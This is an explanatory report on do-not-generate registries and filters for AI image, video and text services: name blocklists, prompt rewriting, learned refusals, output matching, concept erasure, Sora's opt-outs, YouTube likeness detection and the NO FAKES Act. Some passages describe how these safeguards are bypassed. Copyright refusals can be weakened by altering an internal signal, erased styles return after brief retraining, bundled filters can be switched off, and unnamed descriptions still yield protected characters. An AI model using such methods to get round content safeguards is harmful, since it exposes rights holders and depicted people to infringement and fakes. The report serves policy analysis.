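Names also make poor identifiers. In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error whenever it tried to write "David Mayer". They soon found other names with the same effect, including Brian Hood and Jonathan Turley. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT falsely said he had gone to prison for bribery. Turley, an American law professor, had complained that ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment allegation against him. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged David Mayer's name by mistake, and it unblocked the name within days.

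ChatGPT stopped mid-answer, so the check evidently acted on the output and not only on the prompt. It affected everyone with a listed name. A teacher, for instance, could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list that included a pupil called David Mayer. If 500 people share the illustrator's name, blocking it to protect her would make the service less useful to the other 499. A registry would also need to record details such as her profession, and the service would have to work out from the context which person a user meant.

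### Rewriting the prompt

With DALL·E 3, a language model first rewrites the user's request as a longer description that is supposed to avoid protected characters. This is less frustrating than a refusal because the user still gets a picture.

He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, simulated prompt rewriting by a language model with 50 well-known characters. Given only the names, the image model Playground v2.5 produced recognisable versions of about 30. Given the rewritten prompts, it still produced about 14. For example, the language model removed Mario's name but kept his moustache and clothes. Rewrites that failed contained more of the words that often accompany a character's name in LAION's captions. Misspelled names, which might get past a prompt list, generally did not produce the character.

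The researchers got better results by adding a negative prompt, a list of things that the picture should not contain. At each step of removing noise, the model makes one prediction, *p*, for the ordinary prompt and another, *n*, for the negative prompt. It then uses

*n* + *s*(*p* − *n*),

where *s* is greater than 1. This moves the result past *p* in the direction away from *n*, and so away from the unwanted features.

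With the character's name and ten associated words in the negative prompt, the count fell to about 21 for the original prompts and about 4 for the rewritten ones. The pictures still matched the general request, such as one for a cartoon mouse. A video model improved less, from about 28 characters to 11. A real service would first have to work out which character a prompt might produce, but in the main experiments the character was already known.

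A simpler variant leaves the user's prompt unchanged and adds an instruction to be creative and avoid infringement. *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting* (2025) reports producing a non-infringing picture this way.

### Refusals learned in training

A developer can train a language model to decline requests for protected material by showing it many such requests paired with refusals. The model may then refuse similar requests that nobody listed, such as one for the lyrics of a different song.

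Training a model to refuse requests works poorly with a registry. If 1,000 owners register on Monday, a company can add their names to a prompt list the same day. To teach the model 1,000 new refusals, the company would have to train a new version and check that it still answered ordinary questions about those works.

Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can also weaken its refusals by altering its internals, which users of a hosted service can't do. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes an internal signal linked to copyright refusals in a language model. Turning that signal down made the model refuse less.

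### Comparing the finished output

Checking the output can catch a character that the user never named. This works best when the company can define a copy precisely, as with code. GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, has a setting that compares each suggestion, along with about 150 characters of surrounding code, against public code on GitHub. If they match or nearly match, Copilot withholds the suggestion. Programmers don't have to register anything, because the public code serves as the list. Comparing a fairly long stretch keeps the filter from blocking short phrases that appear in thousands of programs.

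In October 2022 Tim Davis, a computer scientist at Texas A&M University, complained that even with this setting on, Copilot had produced large chunks of his code. One of Copilot's creators replied that the output was similar but different. Both could be right, because code with new variable names and reordered lines can do the same job without matching the original.

Pictures are harder to compare. A fingerprint of a frame from a film won't match a new drawing of the same character, so a service needs a neural network that recognises the character. Hoag and colleagues tested 14 general-purpose vision models on 14,809 pictures and chose the one with the best overall score. It classified 67.7% of them correctly. Judging by its published scores, it found about 86% of the pictures that showed a listed subject, but also flagged nearly half of those that did not. These were hard cases, since they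 came from searches and prompts for famous subjects. Even so, a service that used this model as a filter would withhold many harmless pictures.

Checking a video takes more work than checking an image, because ten seconds at 24 frames a second contain 240 frames and a character may appear in only a few. *Copyright Leakage Detection in AI Generated Videos* (2026) presents a test set of 500 generated videos for comparing detectors. Half were generated from reference images of copyrighted subjects and half from text alone. The paper treats the text-only videos as free of copyrighted content, which is doubtful because He and colleagues obtained recognisable characters from text alone.

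### Removing a concept from the weights

Developers can also edit the model itself, for example by training it until a painter's name affects the picture no more than a neutral word would. The service then needs no extra check. But the developer has to repeat the edit for new registry entries, and removing one painter may make the model worse at imitating others with similar styles.

The edit may not last either. In *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026), researchers used six methods to remove Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then briefly trained each edited model on pictures in that style. With one method, the style appeared in 1% of test pictures before this training and in all of them afterwards. With the most durable method, the share rose from 8% to 27.5%. With the other four, it was at least 81.5% after the training.

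The paper notes that this may be useful if the reason for removing a concept changes. An owner who withdrew an opt-out could benefit, but so could a user who wanted to get around one.

A removed style can also return when no one is trying to restore it. People often use DreamBooth to teach an image model a new subject, such as their own dog, from a few photographs. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) found that concepts removed by several existing methods partly came back after such training, and that the paper's own method was more resistant to this.

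### Sora 2's opt-out for characters

OpenAI launched Sora 2, which generates video with sound, and an app for sharing the videos on 30 September 2025. Users could generate copyrighted characters unless the owners opted out, but could depict real people only if those people had opted in. OpenAI refused blanket requests covering everything a studio or artist owned. Owners had to ask OpenAI to block each character or flag individual videos, as *OpenAI's "Sora" Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate* (2025) explains.

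One Sora user put the McDonald's mascot into an episode of a dating show. Sora also generated entire episodes of *South Park*, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens Sora 2 safeguards after Bryan Cranston's likeness appears without consent*. The Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the main Hollywood studios, objected that OpenAI, not copyright owners, was responsible for preventing infringement, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Legal Chief Moves Nimbly When Copyright Backlash Hits*.

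OpenAI reversed course three days after the launch. In *Sora update #1*, its chief executive, Altman, promised owners "more granular control" over their characters, including the option to forbid all use. He also proposed sharing revenue with owners who allowed their characters, and warned that some unwanted videos might still get through. Bloomberg Government calls the new policy opt-in, while Cartoon Brew describes it as closer to Sora's opt-in rule for people. Altman's post did not say outright that OpenAI would block every character whose owner had not replied.

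OpenAI had earlier opposed opt-outs from training, arguing that they were hard to implement. Jackson suggests that blocking a named character at generation may be easier than removing it from the training data afterwards. That would explain why a company might accept opt-outs from generation but resist opt-outs from training.

Sora closed before anyone could learn how well the new controls worked over time. In December 2025, Disney agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and license more than 200 characters for Sora. But OpenAI shut Sora down in March 2026 because it used too much computing power, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*. According to a notice on OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025), the product has been unavailable since 26 April.

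The Disney deal also ended, according to *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora* (杨, 2026). The article cites a report by the technology publication The Information that OpenAI was discussing handing Sora to a start-up co-founded by the film producer Jeffrey Katzenberg. The two sides had not agreed on terms, and it was unclear whether the start-up would get the model's weights.

### Studios' agreements and lawsuits

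In February 2026 the MPA sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter over a fake video of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt. Studios complained that ByteDance's video model, Seedance, could generate their characters without permission. In August the MPA and ByteDance signed an agreement on safeguards for Seedance and the image model Seedream. ByteDance said newer versions had stronger protections, according to Business Standard's *China's ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood trade group* (2026). But the two sides did not readily share details (Knapp, *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok*, 2026). So an independent illustrator can't tell whether the safeguards cover anyone besides the big studios.

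Disney also licenses some uses. According to *Sora关门、TikTok开门，迪士尼IP授权“换轨”* (毕, 2026), it announced on 5 August 2026 that TikTok creators could use material from hundreds of its titles. A do-not-generate list would have to record such permissions, because a match alone doesn't show that a use is unlicensed.

Other studios have taken their demands for blocking to a US court. Disney and Universal sued the image service Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. followed. Disney and Universal argued that Midjourney already blocked violent and sexual pictures and could block their characters in the same way. On 29 September 2026, a magistrate judge approved a procedure for Midjourney to copy the training images and videos for versions 4 to 8 into storage controlled by the studios' lawyers (PayAuthors, *Magistrate judge approves a protocol*, 2026).

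Midjourney is also trying to narrow the case by citing a March Supreme Court ruling that limited internet providers' liability for their customers' infringement. The studios reply that the ruling does not protect a company that intentionally promotes infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. If Midjourney wins this point, image services will have less legal reason to block what their users request, though they could still be liable for their own copying.

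### How often protected characters still appear

In March 2026 Hoag and colleagues gave 14 image models 1,809 prompts about 201 celebrities, fictional characters and company logos. Some prompts named the subject and others only described it. The models refused very different shares:

| Model | Prompts refused |
|---|---|
| Amazon Titan Image G2 | 50% |
| Amazon Nova Canvas | 37% |
| Runway Gen-4 Image | 31% |
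| OpenAI GPT Image 1 | 16% |
| OpenAI DALL·E 3 | 11% |
| Google Nano Banana | 11% |
| Google Imagen 3 | 6% |
| Google Imagen 4 | 5% |
| Three hosted Stability AI models | 1% each |
| Three downloaded open-weight models | 0% |

Every model produced recognisable protected subjects for more than 10% of the prompts, and most did so for 30% to 45%. The average was about 50% when the prompt named the subject and 27% to 28% when it did not. A 2024 study by He and colleagues found a similar weakness: 60-word descriptions that left out the name produced about 24 of the 50 characters tested, and sometimes as few as two generic words were enough.

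The Amazon and Runway models refused about 80% of prompts that named a subject. They hardly ever refused company logos, which made up most of the prompts they accepted. This is consistent with lists of blocked names that include superheroes and actors but few brands. DALL·E 3, by contrast, refused logos more often than any other category.

The rates at which protected subjects appeared are probably too high, because Hoag and colleagues measured them with the vision model that flagged many harmless pictures. The prompts were also far from a random sample of what people ask for, since each aimed at a particular subject. The differences between models are therefore more informative than the exact percentages. Providers may also have changed their filters since March.

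### Refusing lawful requests

A filter's error rate should count the lawful pictures it blocks as well as the protected characters it misses, because a service could keep every protected character from appearing by refusing all requests. Suppose people request 10 million pictures a day, and 2% of them would show a listed character without permission. A filter that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would block 180,000 pictures correctly and 98,000 by mistake, so more than a third of its refusals would be wrong.

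Even a filter that recognised characters perfectly would block some lawful parodies. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* sets out the EU's test for parody, from the Court of Justice's 2014 Deckmyn judgment. A parody must evoke the original while being noticeably different from it, and must express humour or mockery. Courts also weigh the owner's interests against freedom of expression, and a discriminatory parody may not get protection. A parody of a character therefore has to keep the character recognisable, which is what causes the filter to block it.

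Neither Hoag and colleagues nor He and colleagues tested requests for parody, so their refusal rates don't measure how often services block it. Hoag and colleagues used descriptions without names to represent people who don't intend to copy anything, and the models refused 7% to 8% of these on average. Amazon's Titan refused more detailed descriptions more often, blocking 29% of 30-word descriptions and 42% of 60-word ones.

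Users whose requests are refused also get little information they could use to appeal. The services that Hoag and colleagues tested reported only that content moderation had blocked the request, not whether the cause was a name in the prompt, a resemblance in the picture or a mistake.

### Filters and downloadable weights

The open-weight models refused nothing because the researchers ran them without these outside checks. The prompt list, the language model that rewrites prompts and the program that inspects pictures are separate software on the company's servers, and a person who downloads the weights can run the model without them. A developer can include a filter in the download, as Stability AI did with Stable Diffusion to block sexual images, but users can switch it off in the code.

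Learned refusals and concept removal change the model itself, so downloaded copies include them. But the owner of a copy can weaken them with further training, and the developer can't send a new list to that copy. If 50,000 people download a model in May and the illustrator registers in June, hosted services can start blocking her name at once, but the developer can't add it to the 50,000 copies already downloaded.

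## Registries of faces and voices

Because many people can share a name, a likeness registry would record faces and voices, along with what each person allows. If the illustrator wanted to keep her own face out of generated pictures, the process would have five steps:

1. She proves who she is, for example with a passport and a short live video, so that a stranger can't enrol her face.
2. She supplies pictures of her face or recordings of her voice.
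3. A neural network turns them into an embedding, which the registry stores with her instructions.
4. Whenever an image, video or voice service finishes an output, it computes an embedding for each face or voice in it and compares these with the stored ones.
5. If one matches, the service withholds the output or asks her permission.

The network has to recognise her in a picture that nobody has seen before. Developers train such networks on many photographs of each of many people, until two pictures of one person give similar embeddings and pictures of different people don't. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but three are enough to show the comparison:

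| Face | Embedding | Similarity to the enrolled face |
|---|---|---|
| The illustrator, as enrolled | 0.6, 0.8, 0 | 1 |
| A generated picture of her | 0.8, 0.6, 0 | 0.96 |
| A generated picture of someone else | 0, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.48 |

The service calculates the similarity by multiplying the numbers in the same position in each list and adding the results. For the generated picture of her, that is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 = 0.96. If the service treats anything above 0.9 as a match, it blocks this picture and lets the other through.

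Voice embeddings work the same way with recordings. A match shows only that two faces or voices are alike, so a real photograph of the illustrator would match as well as a fake one, and a photograph of her twin sister might too.

### False matches among a million faces

Suppose the network wrongly matches two different people once in every million comparisons. If *N* people have enrolled, the chance that an invented face, resembling nobody in particular, matches at least one of them is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ᴺ:

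| People enrolled | Chance of at least one false match |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63.2% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% |

A service that made 10 million pictures a day, each with one invented face, would wrongly block about 100,000 of them (1%) if 10,000 people were enrolled, and about 6.3 million if a million were. To keep wrongful blocks at 1% with a million people enrolled, the network would need a false-match rate of about one in 100 million. Raising the match threshold could achieve this, but the service would then miss more pictures that do show enrolled people.

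The formula assumes that comparisons between faces are independent, but they aren't. Someone with common features will get more false matches than someone with unusual ones, so the errors would fall unevenly on the people enrolled and on the users who happen to generate similar faces.

Most requests don't concern a real person, so a service can avoid most errors by checking only for people the user names or supplies a picture of. If a prompt names the illustrator, the service only has to compare the output with her entry, and the chance of a false match falls to one in a million. Even if 500 enrolled people share her name, the chance is only one in 2,000.

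An uploaded photograph helps less than a name. Unless the user says who is in it, the service has to search the whole registry for that face, and a photograph of someone who isn't registered has the same 63% chance of a false match. Suppose that 2% of the 10 million daily requests name one person and another 1% include a photograph. The named requests would produce about one false match every five days, and the photographs would produce about 63,000 a day, which is still only a hundredth of the original 6.3 million.

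The narrower check misses people a user describes but doesn't name. A prompt for a bald chemistry teacher cooking drugs in the New Mexico desert could produce the face of Bryan Cranston, the actor who played that part in *Breaking Bad*. A service could cover such cases by comparing every output with a short list of very recognisable people and checking for everyone else only when a request names or pictures them. With 10,000 people on the short list, about 1% of invented faces would match someone on it by mistake.

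### Sora's cameos

OpenAI built a consent-based version of this system into Sora. A user who wanted to appear in videos made a short recording of their face and voice, which Sora used to verify their identity and copy their likeness. The user then chose who could make videos with this "cameo" and could withdraw permission later.

The boxer and internet personality Jake Paul let other Sora users generate videos of him, including some that showed him giving make-up tutorials and robbing a shop. Scientific American's *Jake Paul’s Sora Stunt Previews Risks and Rewards of a Deepfake Marketplace* reports that, by his own account, the videos received more than a billion views in six days. Paul, who had invested in OpenAI, treated this as publicity. But as the article points out, someone who consents to being copied can still be harmed by what strangers write in the prompts, so a registry entry needs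 to record more than yes or no.

Sora's opt-in rule for real people also didn't stop users from generating Cranston without his permission. He discovered this soon after the launch and went to the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. In October 2025 OpenAI, the union and others in Hollywood issued a joint statement promising "strengthened guardrails" for people who had not opted in, as quoted in Biometric Update's *OpenAI puts more guardrails on celebrity likenesses after Cranston leads pushback*. The company also endorsed the principles of the NO FAKES Act, a bill then before the US Congress. Sora's policy already required consent from living people, so Cranston won better enforcement of it.

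Enforcement is difficult because a service has no cameo of people who never enrolled. To block Cranston's face, it has to recognise him from his name in the prompt or from an embedding computed from public photographs. The service may therefore need a blocklist entry for each of the people who most want to stay out of its system.

### Martin Luther King Jr. and the estates of the dead

Dead people can't record a cameo, and Sora's users at first generated videos of them freely. Some showed the civil rights leader Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store and making racist remarks. OpenAI blocked his likeness after his estate complained. His daughter Bernice King had asked people on social media to stop. The daughter of the comedian Robin Williams, who was receiving fakes of her father, had made the same request.

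The King case led to an opt-out for some of the dead. OpenAI told the entertainment news site TheWrap (*Protecting Your Likeness From AI*) that an estate or its authorised representative could ask it to block public figures who were "recently deceased". King had been dead for 57 years, so the company evidently made exceptions, and the limit was unclear. Videos of Michael Jackson and the television painter Bob Ross were still on the app at the time. OpenAI defended depictions of historical figures on free speech grounds but accepted that estates should have a say.

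Sora was supposed to protect living people even if they did nothing, but users could depict a dead person until someone with proof of authority objected. TheWrap notes that King's estate is well known and has resources. A less famous musician's heirs might not know that the videos exist. Sora's closure in spring 2026 ended these arrangements before OpenAI had worked out a general rule.

### YouTube's likeness detection

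YouTube runs the largest system that outsiders can examine in any detail. It searches for faces in uploaded videos, whichever program made them, so it can catch the output of an open-weight model running on someone's own computer. It can't stop anyone from generating a video or posting it elsewhere.

To enrol, a person gives YouTube a government-issued ID and a short selfie video. The company computes a face template from the selfie and the person's existing YouTube videos. It searches each new upload once, but doesn't search videos that were already on the site. Matches go into a list for the person to review, which sometimes includes real footage. For each match, the person can ask for removal on privacy grounds, make a copyright complaint if the video reuses their own footage, or leave it up.

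Because a person reviews each match, a false one takes a little time to dismiss instead of blocking a stranger's video, but that time can add up. If new uploads contained 10 million faces a day and the system made one error per million comparisons, each enrolled person would get ten false matches a day, however many others had enrolled. YouTube can shorten the list by leaving out videos that don't seem altered or generated.

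Access to YouTube's likeness detection tool began with celebrities and reached the public in about two years. YouTube first announced the tool in December 2024, naming the Creative Artists Agency (CAA), which represents film stars and athletes, as its partner (Rijo, 2026, *Likeness detection*). Six well-known creators or channels were testing it by April 2025. It opened to channels in YouTube's revenue-sharing programme that October, to a pilot group of politicians, officials and journalists in March 2026, to talent agencies and their clients in April, and to every creator aged 18 or over in May. On 8 December, anyone with a YouTube account could enrol through the mobile app (Bell, 2026, *Anyone with a YouTube account can now enroll in its deepfake detection*).

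In September 2026 YouTube added voice to its face-based likeness detection to make matches more accurate, according to Macdonald (2026) in *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*. This is narrower than searching for voices on their own. On 4 December YouTube began rolling out a separate tool for simulated singing voices, which Diab (2026), its head of recorded-music business development, announced in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*. Artists can either ask for a matching track to be removed or leave it up.

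The number of people enrolled is not public. The only indication of results is that YouTube called the number of removals "very small", as eWeek's *YouTube Expands AI Likeness Detection to Celebrities* reports. This could mean that harmful fakes are rare on the site, that the tool misses them, that enrolled people are content to leave most matches up, or that YouTube rejects many of their requests. Publishing the numbers of enrolled people, matches, removal requests and removals would distinguish between these explanations.

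That description also predates August 2026, when YouTube began allowing a match to become a likeness claim, which can block a video completely. The uploader can dispute the claim by arguing that the person consented, that the video is parody, satire or in the public interest, that it wasn't altered or generated, or that the person isn't in it. Rijo (2026), in *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos*, reports that a claim carries no penalty for the uploader's channel. A claim also gives the claimant no share of the video's revenue, unlike Content ID, YouTube's older system for copyrighted material, which lets owners earn money from a match.

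### Agencies and monitoring firms

Talent agencies and specialist companies keep their own likeness records. CAA stores scans of clients' faces and bodies and recordings of their voices in its CAA Vault, mainly so that clients can license digital doubles on their own terms. Firms such as Loti and Vermillio search websites and social networks for a client's face or voice and ask the sites to take down fakes. Some agencies also sent OpenAI opt-out notices for their clients.

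The systems differ most in where they act and who can join:

| System | Who can join | What it searches | What follows a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora cameos, until 2026 | Any user who made a recording | Requests and videos within Sora | The video goes ahead if the person's settings allow it |
| YouTube likeness detection | Adults with an account | New uploads to YouTube | The person reviews it and can ask for removal or a block |
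| Agencies and monitoring firms | Clients | Sites the firm can search | The firm asks the site to remove it |

None of them is a shared do-not-generate list. An actor who has enrolled with YouTube and an agency would still have to approach every other video generator separately. The agencies are probably best placed to create a shared list, because they have already verified their clients' identities and have their scans, but they have little reason to open it to people they don't represent.

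### The NO FAKES Act

YouTube bases these removals on its own privacy policy. The United States has a federal takedown law for copyright but no such framework for likeness, as Axios reports in *YouTube expands likeness detection to all creators* (2025). The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would create one. The version that came out of committee in June would give every individual the right to authorise digital replicas, which it defines as new, computer-generated and highly realistic representations that people can readily identify as that individual's voice or appearance.

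The bill relies on notices. A person who finds a fake writes to the platform's registered agent, saying who the fake depicts and where it is. The platform must remove it as soon as is technically and practically feasible. A site for user uploads must also remove later copies that match the fake's digital fingerprint, a code that is "unique to a specific piece of material". This code identifies the video, not the face, so if someone generates a second fake of the illustrator in a different room, she has to send another notice. The bill imposes no other duty to look for replicas.

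The bill requires even less of companies that make generators. They are liable only for a product that is primarily designed or marketed to produce unauthorised replicas of specific people, or that has little other commercial use. A general video model such as Sora would not meet this definition. The bill would therefore support takedowns after publication, but it wouldn't require anyone to run a do-not-generate registry of living people.

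The bill does create a registry for the dead. The right passes to heirs and lasts ten years after death. They can renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after death, if they show recent authorised public use of the voice or likeness, which includes selling the person's old recordings. A renewal takes effect only when the heirs file a notice with the Register of Copyrights, who would publish a searchable directory listing each dead person's name and the right holder's contact details.

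King died in 1968. His estate would have 90 days from the law's effective date to register, would need to show authorised use in the two years before the law passed, and would lose the right in 2038 at the latest. A video service could use the directory to find out whom to ask about him, but wouldn't find a face there to compare with its videos.

The bill has wide support but has stalled. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it by voice vote on 18 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). TikTok, YouTube and SAG-AFTRA back it. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that one of its sponsors, Marsha Blackburn, tried to pass it by unanimous consent on 30 September, but Ted Cruz objected. PolicyRisk lists the House version, H.R. 8915, as introduced. Unless both chambers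 pass the bill before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### California and Denmark

California has kept a register of rights to dead celebrities' likenesses for decades. The state protects a celebrity's likeness for 70 years after death, and heirs or other rights holders file a claim with the Secretary of State, who posts the claims online. They can't recover damages for uses that occurred before they filed. Since January 2025 they have also been able to sue for at least $10,000 over an unauthorised digital replica in a film or recording. The NO FAKES Act would override later state laws on replicas but preserve any right to sue that existed on 2 January 2025, so California's should survive.

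Like the proposed federal directory, California's register lists who claims the rights and contains no biometric data, so it is cheap to run and easy to publish. It would have helped OpenAI, which needed to know whether the person asking it to block a dead singer's likeness represented the estate.

In June 2025 Denmark's government announced a plan to protect people's faces and voices without a register. It would amend copyright law so that people could demand the removal of realistic digital imitations of their face, body or voice. The right would last until 50 years after death and would allow satire and parody. Under the original timetable, the law would take effect on 31 March 2026. The illustrator would not have to enrol, but she or somebody else would have to find each fake.

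### Giving up a face to protect it

To be protected by face matching, people have to hand over the data they want to protect. Unlike a stolen password, exposed biometric data can't be reset, according to Scientific American. A face embedding is also more sensitive than the picture hashes that StopNCII collects, because whoever holds it can look for that person in any photograph or video.

YouTube partly answers this objection by limiting how it keeps and uses the data. It deletes the selfie video and template when someone leaves the scheme, or after at most three years without a sign-in. It doesn't train generative models on the video or template without consent. The search also examines the faces of everyone else in an upload, including children, but YouTube says it discards those scans at once and can't identify people who haven't enrolled. Outsiders can't inspect the system to check these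 assurances, and a company can change its terms or sell a service along with its data.

The privacy risk also depends on who is enrolling. Thousands of pictures of Cranston are already public, so a company would learn little from his template that it couldn't work out for itself. The illustrator may have only a few photographs online, and she would be giving five companies her passport and face data to guard against a fake that may never appear. A shared registry would hold one copy instead of five but would be a more attractive target for thieves.

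A generator could instead refuse by default any prompt that names a private individual who hasn't given permission. This requires no biometric data from people who don't opt in. It fails when a user uploads a photograph without a name, which is probably how a former partner or classmate would make a fake.

### Celebrities first

YouTube offered its tool to film stars about two years before it offered it to everyone. One technical argument for that order is that a list of 10,000 famous people causes few false matches. Strangers also imitate famous people more often. But the harm isn't confined to them. Biometric Update cites a 2019 estimate that 96% of deepfakes online were pornographic and that nearly all of them showed women who had not consented. The figure is old, but it is a reason to judge a registry by what it does for people who aren't famous.

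The NO FAKES Act covers everyone in principle, but someone who publishes a replica isn't liable if the resemblance is purely coincidental and the person it resembles either isn't publicly known or has a likeness with no commercial value. This exception is sensible because invented faces will often look like somebody. It also means that the illustrator, unlike a film star, can't sue over an accidental double.

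People who are not famous have better protection against sexual fakes than against other kinds. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, whether real or generated, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The law applies whether or not the person is famous or enrolled in a registry.

### Satire and news

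Satire of a president, like parody of a character, needs a recognisable subject, and a news programme may have to show a fake to expose it. The NO FAKES Act exempts both uses, along with documentaries, criticism and scholarship, unless the replica is sexually explicit. YouTube similarly warns politicians in *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists* that detection doesn't guarantee removal, because it wants to preserve parody of powerful people.

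Cruz wasn't satisfied and asked whether the AI videos that President Trump shares, or satire from *The Onion*, could break the law. The trade group NetChoice makes a related argument about incentives, and the bill's penalties support it. A platform that leaves up an unlawful replica owes at least $25,000 per work, and up to $750,000 if it made no good-faith effort to comply, but it faces no comparable penalty for taking down a lawful parody. The bill reduces the damages for a platform that reasonably believed the material wasn't a replica, but good parodies often are replicas, so this may not protect platforms that host them.

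Supporters can point to the new counter-notice. According to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, earlier drafts gave the person who posted the material no formal way to contest its removal. Anyone who sends a false notice also risks $25,000 in damages. But a counter-notice must be signed in front of a notary, while a complaint needs only an electronic signature. The platform may then restore the video after waiting at least 14 days, so a joke about a debate held ten days before an election could not return until after the vote.

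These exceptions are even harder to apply when content is generated. A fake clip of a politician announcing a surrender looks the same whether the user plans to deceive people or to illustrate a lecture on deception, and the service can judge only from the prompt. A reviewer at YouTube can read the title and see the rest of the video, but thousands of people may have watched it by then.

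## How registries are gamed

An opt-out registry gives power to anyone who can add an entry, whether or not they own the work. In December 2022, just after Stability AI agreed to honour opt-outs from Have I Been Trained, reporters uploaded an Atari flyer for the arcade game *Pong*, which they did not own, and opted out several of the matching images. They saw no attempt to check their identity or ownership, according to Ars Technica's *Stability AI plans to let artists opt out of Stable Diffusion 3* (2022).

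This was a harmless test, and there seems to be no documented case of someone sabotaging a do-not-train registry. The best evidence on false claims comes from YouTube, where a claim can earn the claimant money.

### Claiming other people's work

YouTube describes four common kinds of people who abuse its copyright removal form. Impersonators use a false name. Competitors target videos aimed at the same audience as their own, and reputation managers target allegedly defamatory material. Backdaters pretend to have made something before its real author did.

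People could game an opt-out registry by listing work that isn't theirs. A hotel could list a rival's web pages so that AI models learn less about the rival, and a company could list articles that criticise it. Someone could also register an illustrator's picture an hour after the illustrator posts it, then sell developers a licence to train on it. The registry's timestamp would support the false claim of ownership, because it records who registered the picture first, not who drew it.

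Other false claims are mistakes. A news channel once submitted public-domain NASA footage of a Mars rover to YouTube's Content ID system as a reference file. Content ID then made claims against other channels that had used the footage, including NASA's own.

Fraud can be hard to tell from error. In October 2026 the musician Samantha Shokin found that YouTube had removed her recording of a Bulgarian folk song after a complaint from the company Media Nov Records. The song is in the public domain, but the recording was her own. *How an AI Content Mill Put a Real Musician Through Copyright Hell* (Gault, 2026) reports that YouTube rejected both her counterclaims and told her to contact the company, which did not answer her. *AI Music Company Running 500 YouTube Channels* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that the company later withdrew the claim.

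Gault accuses Media Nov of abusing YouTube's automated copyright tools. But dozens of tracks had sampled Shokin's voice, and if Media Nov distributed one of them, that track's fingerprint could have matched her original by accident. The same could happen in an opt-out registry if someone registered a collage that included the heron.

People are more likely to file fraudulent claims when they can make money from them. Owners chose to collect advertising revenue on more than 90% of claims in YouTube's Content ID system in 2025. In 2021 US prosecutors charged two men with taking millions of dollars through false claims to music on YouTube, and both later pleaded guilty. A do-not-train entry earns nothing by itself, so there is less incentive for fraud, but the incentive would grow if registries led to licence fees, as their supporters hope.

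### What the dispute figures show

YouTube's Content ID made about 2.5 billion claims in 2025, and uploaders disputed 12.8 million of them, or 0.51%, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Uploaders won 67.42% of these disputes. Only 10,698 claims reached the stage where the claimant must sue or let the video return, and fewer than 1% of those led to a lawsuit.

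Uploaders disputed few claims and won most of those disputes, but these figures don't show how many claims were wrong. If the only wrong claims were those that uploaders successfully disputed, there were about 8.7 million, or 0.35% of the total. If undisputed claims were wrong as often as disputed ones, there were about 1.7 billion.

YouTube counts a dispute as successful if the claimant releases the claim or doesn't reply within 30 days, so a successful dispute also doesn't prove that the claim was wrong. Some valid claims may lapse because the claimant didn't bother to respond. Plagiarism Today's *7 Takeaways from YouTube's Copyright Transparency Report* doubts that a 30-day wait is a win for the uploader, but accepts that claimants don't automatically reject every dispute.

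In the second half of 2023, 94% of YouTube uploaders whose dispute failed did not appeal, although more than half of all appeals succeeded. An uploader who appeals and loses risks having the video removed and getting a copyright strike. Commenting on similar figures for 2021, the digital rights group EFF wrote that users have neither the time nor the money to lobby YouTube, and can't leave in protest because there is no comparable alternative.

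In 2024, YouTube uploaders disputed 1.13% of manual copyright claims but only 0.54% of automated ones, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. The difference may be because software is more accurate, or because people may handle the harder cases.

In an independent test described in *Out of Tune*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert uploaded several thousand private videos containing music whose copyright status they knew. Content ID flagged 45% of the videos it should have left alone and missed 45% of those it should have flagged. The researchers blame the wrongful flags on copyright trolls, who claim rights they do not have.

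The share of all claims that are wrong can be much lower than 45%, because it depends on how many uploads contain free music. Suppose 95 of every 100 uploads contain protected music and five contain free music. At these error rates, Content ID would flag about 52 of the protected uploads and two of the free ones, so only about 4% of its claims would be wrong. Anyone who used free music would still have nearly an even chance of getting a claim.

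False entries in an opt-out registry would probably be disputed even less often. Shokin noticed that her video had disappeared, but nothing visible happens when a developer leaves a picture out of a dataset.

### How much proof to require

YouTube's removal tools illustrate the choice between an open registry and a closed one. Anyone can use its removal form, and 295,531 rights holders did so in 2025. Reviewers judged more than 6% of requests made through the form that year to be probable false claims of ownership. The form's rate of attempted abuse was more than ten times that of YouTube's other removal tools, which restrict access.

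Open systems can also attract careless bulk claims, because a sender who pays nothing per request has little reason to check each one. TorrentFreak's *A DMCA "Bot War"* reports that Google Search processed more than five billion copyright removal requests in 2025, but many of the addresses were not in its index.

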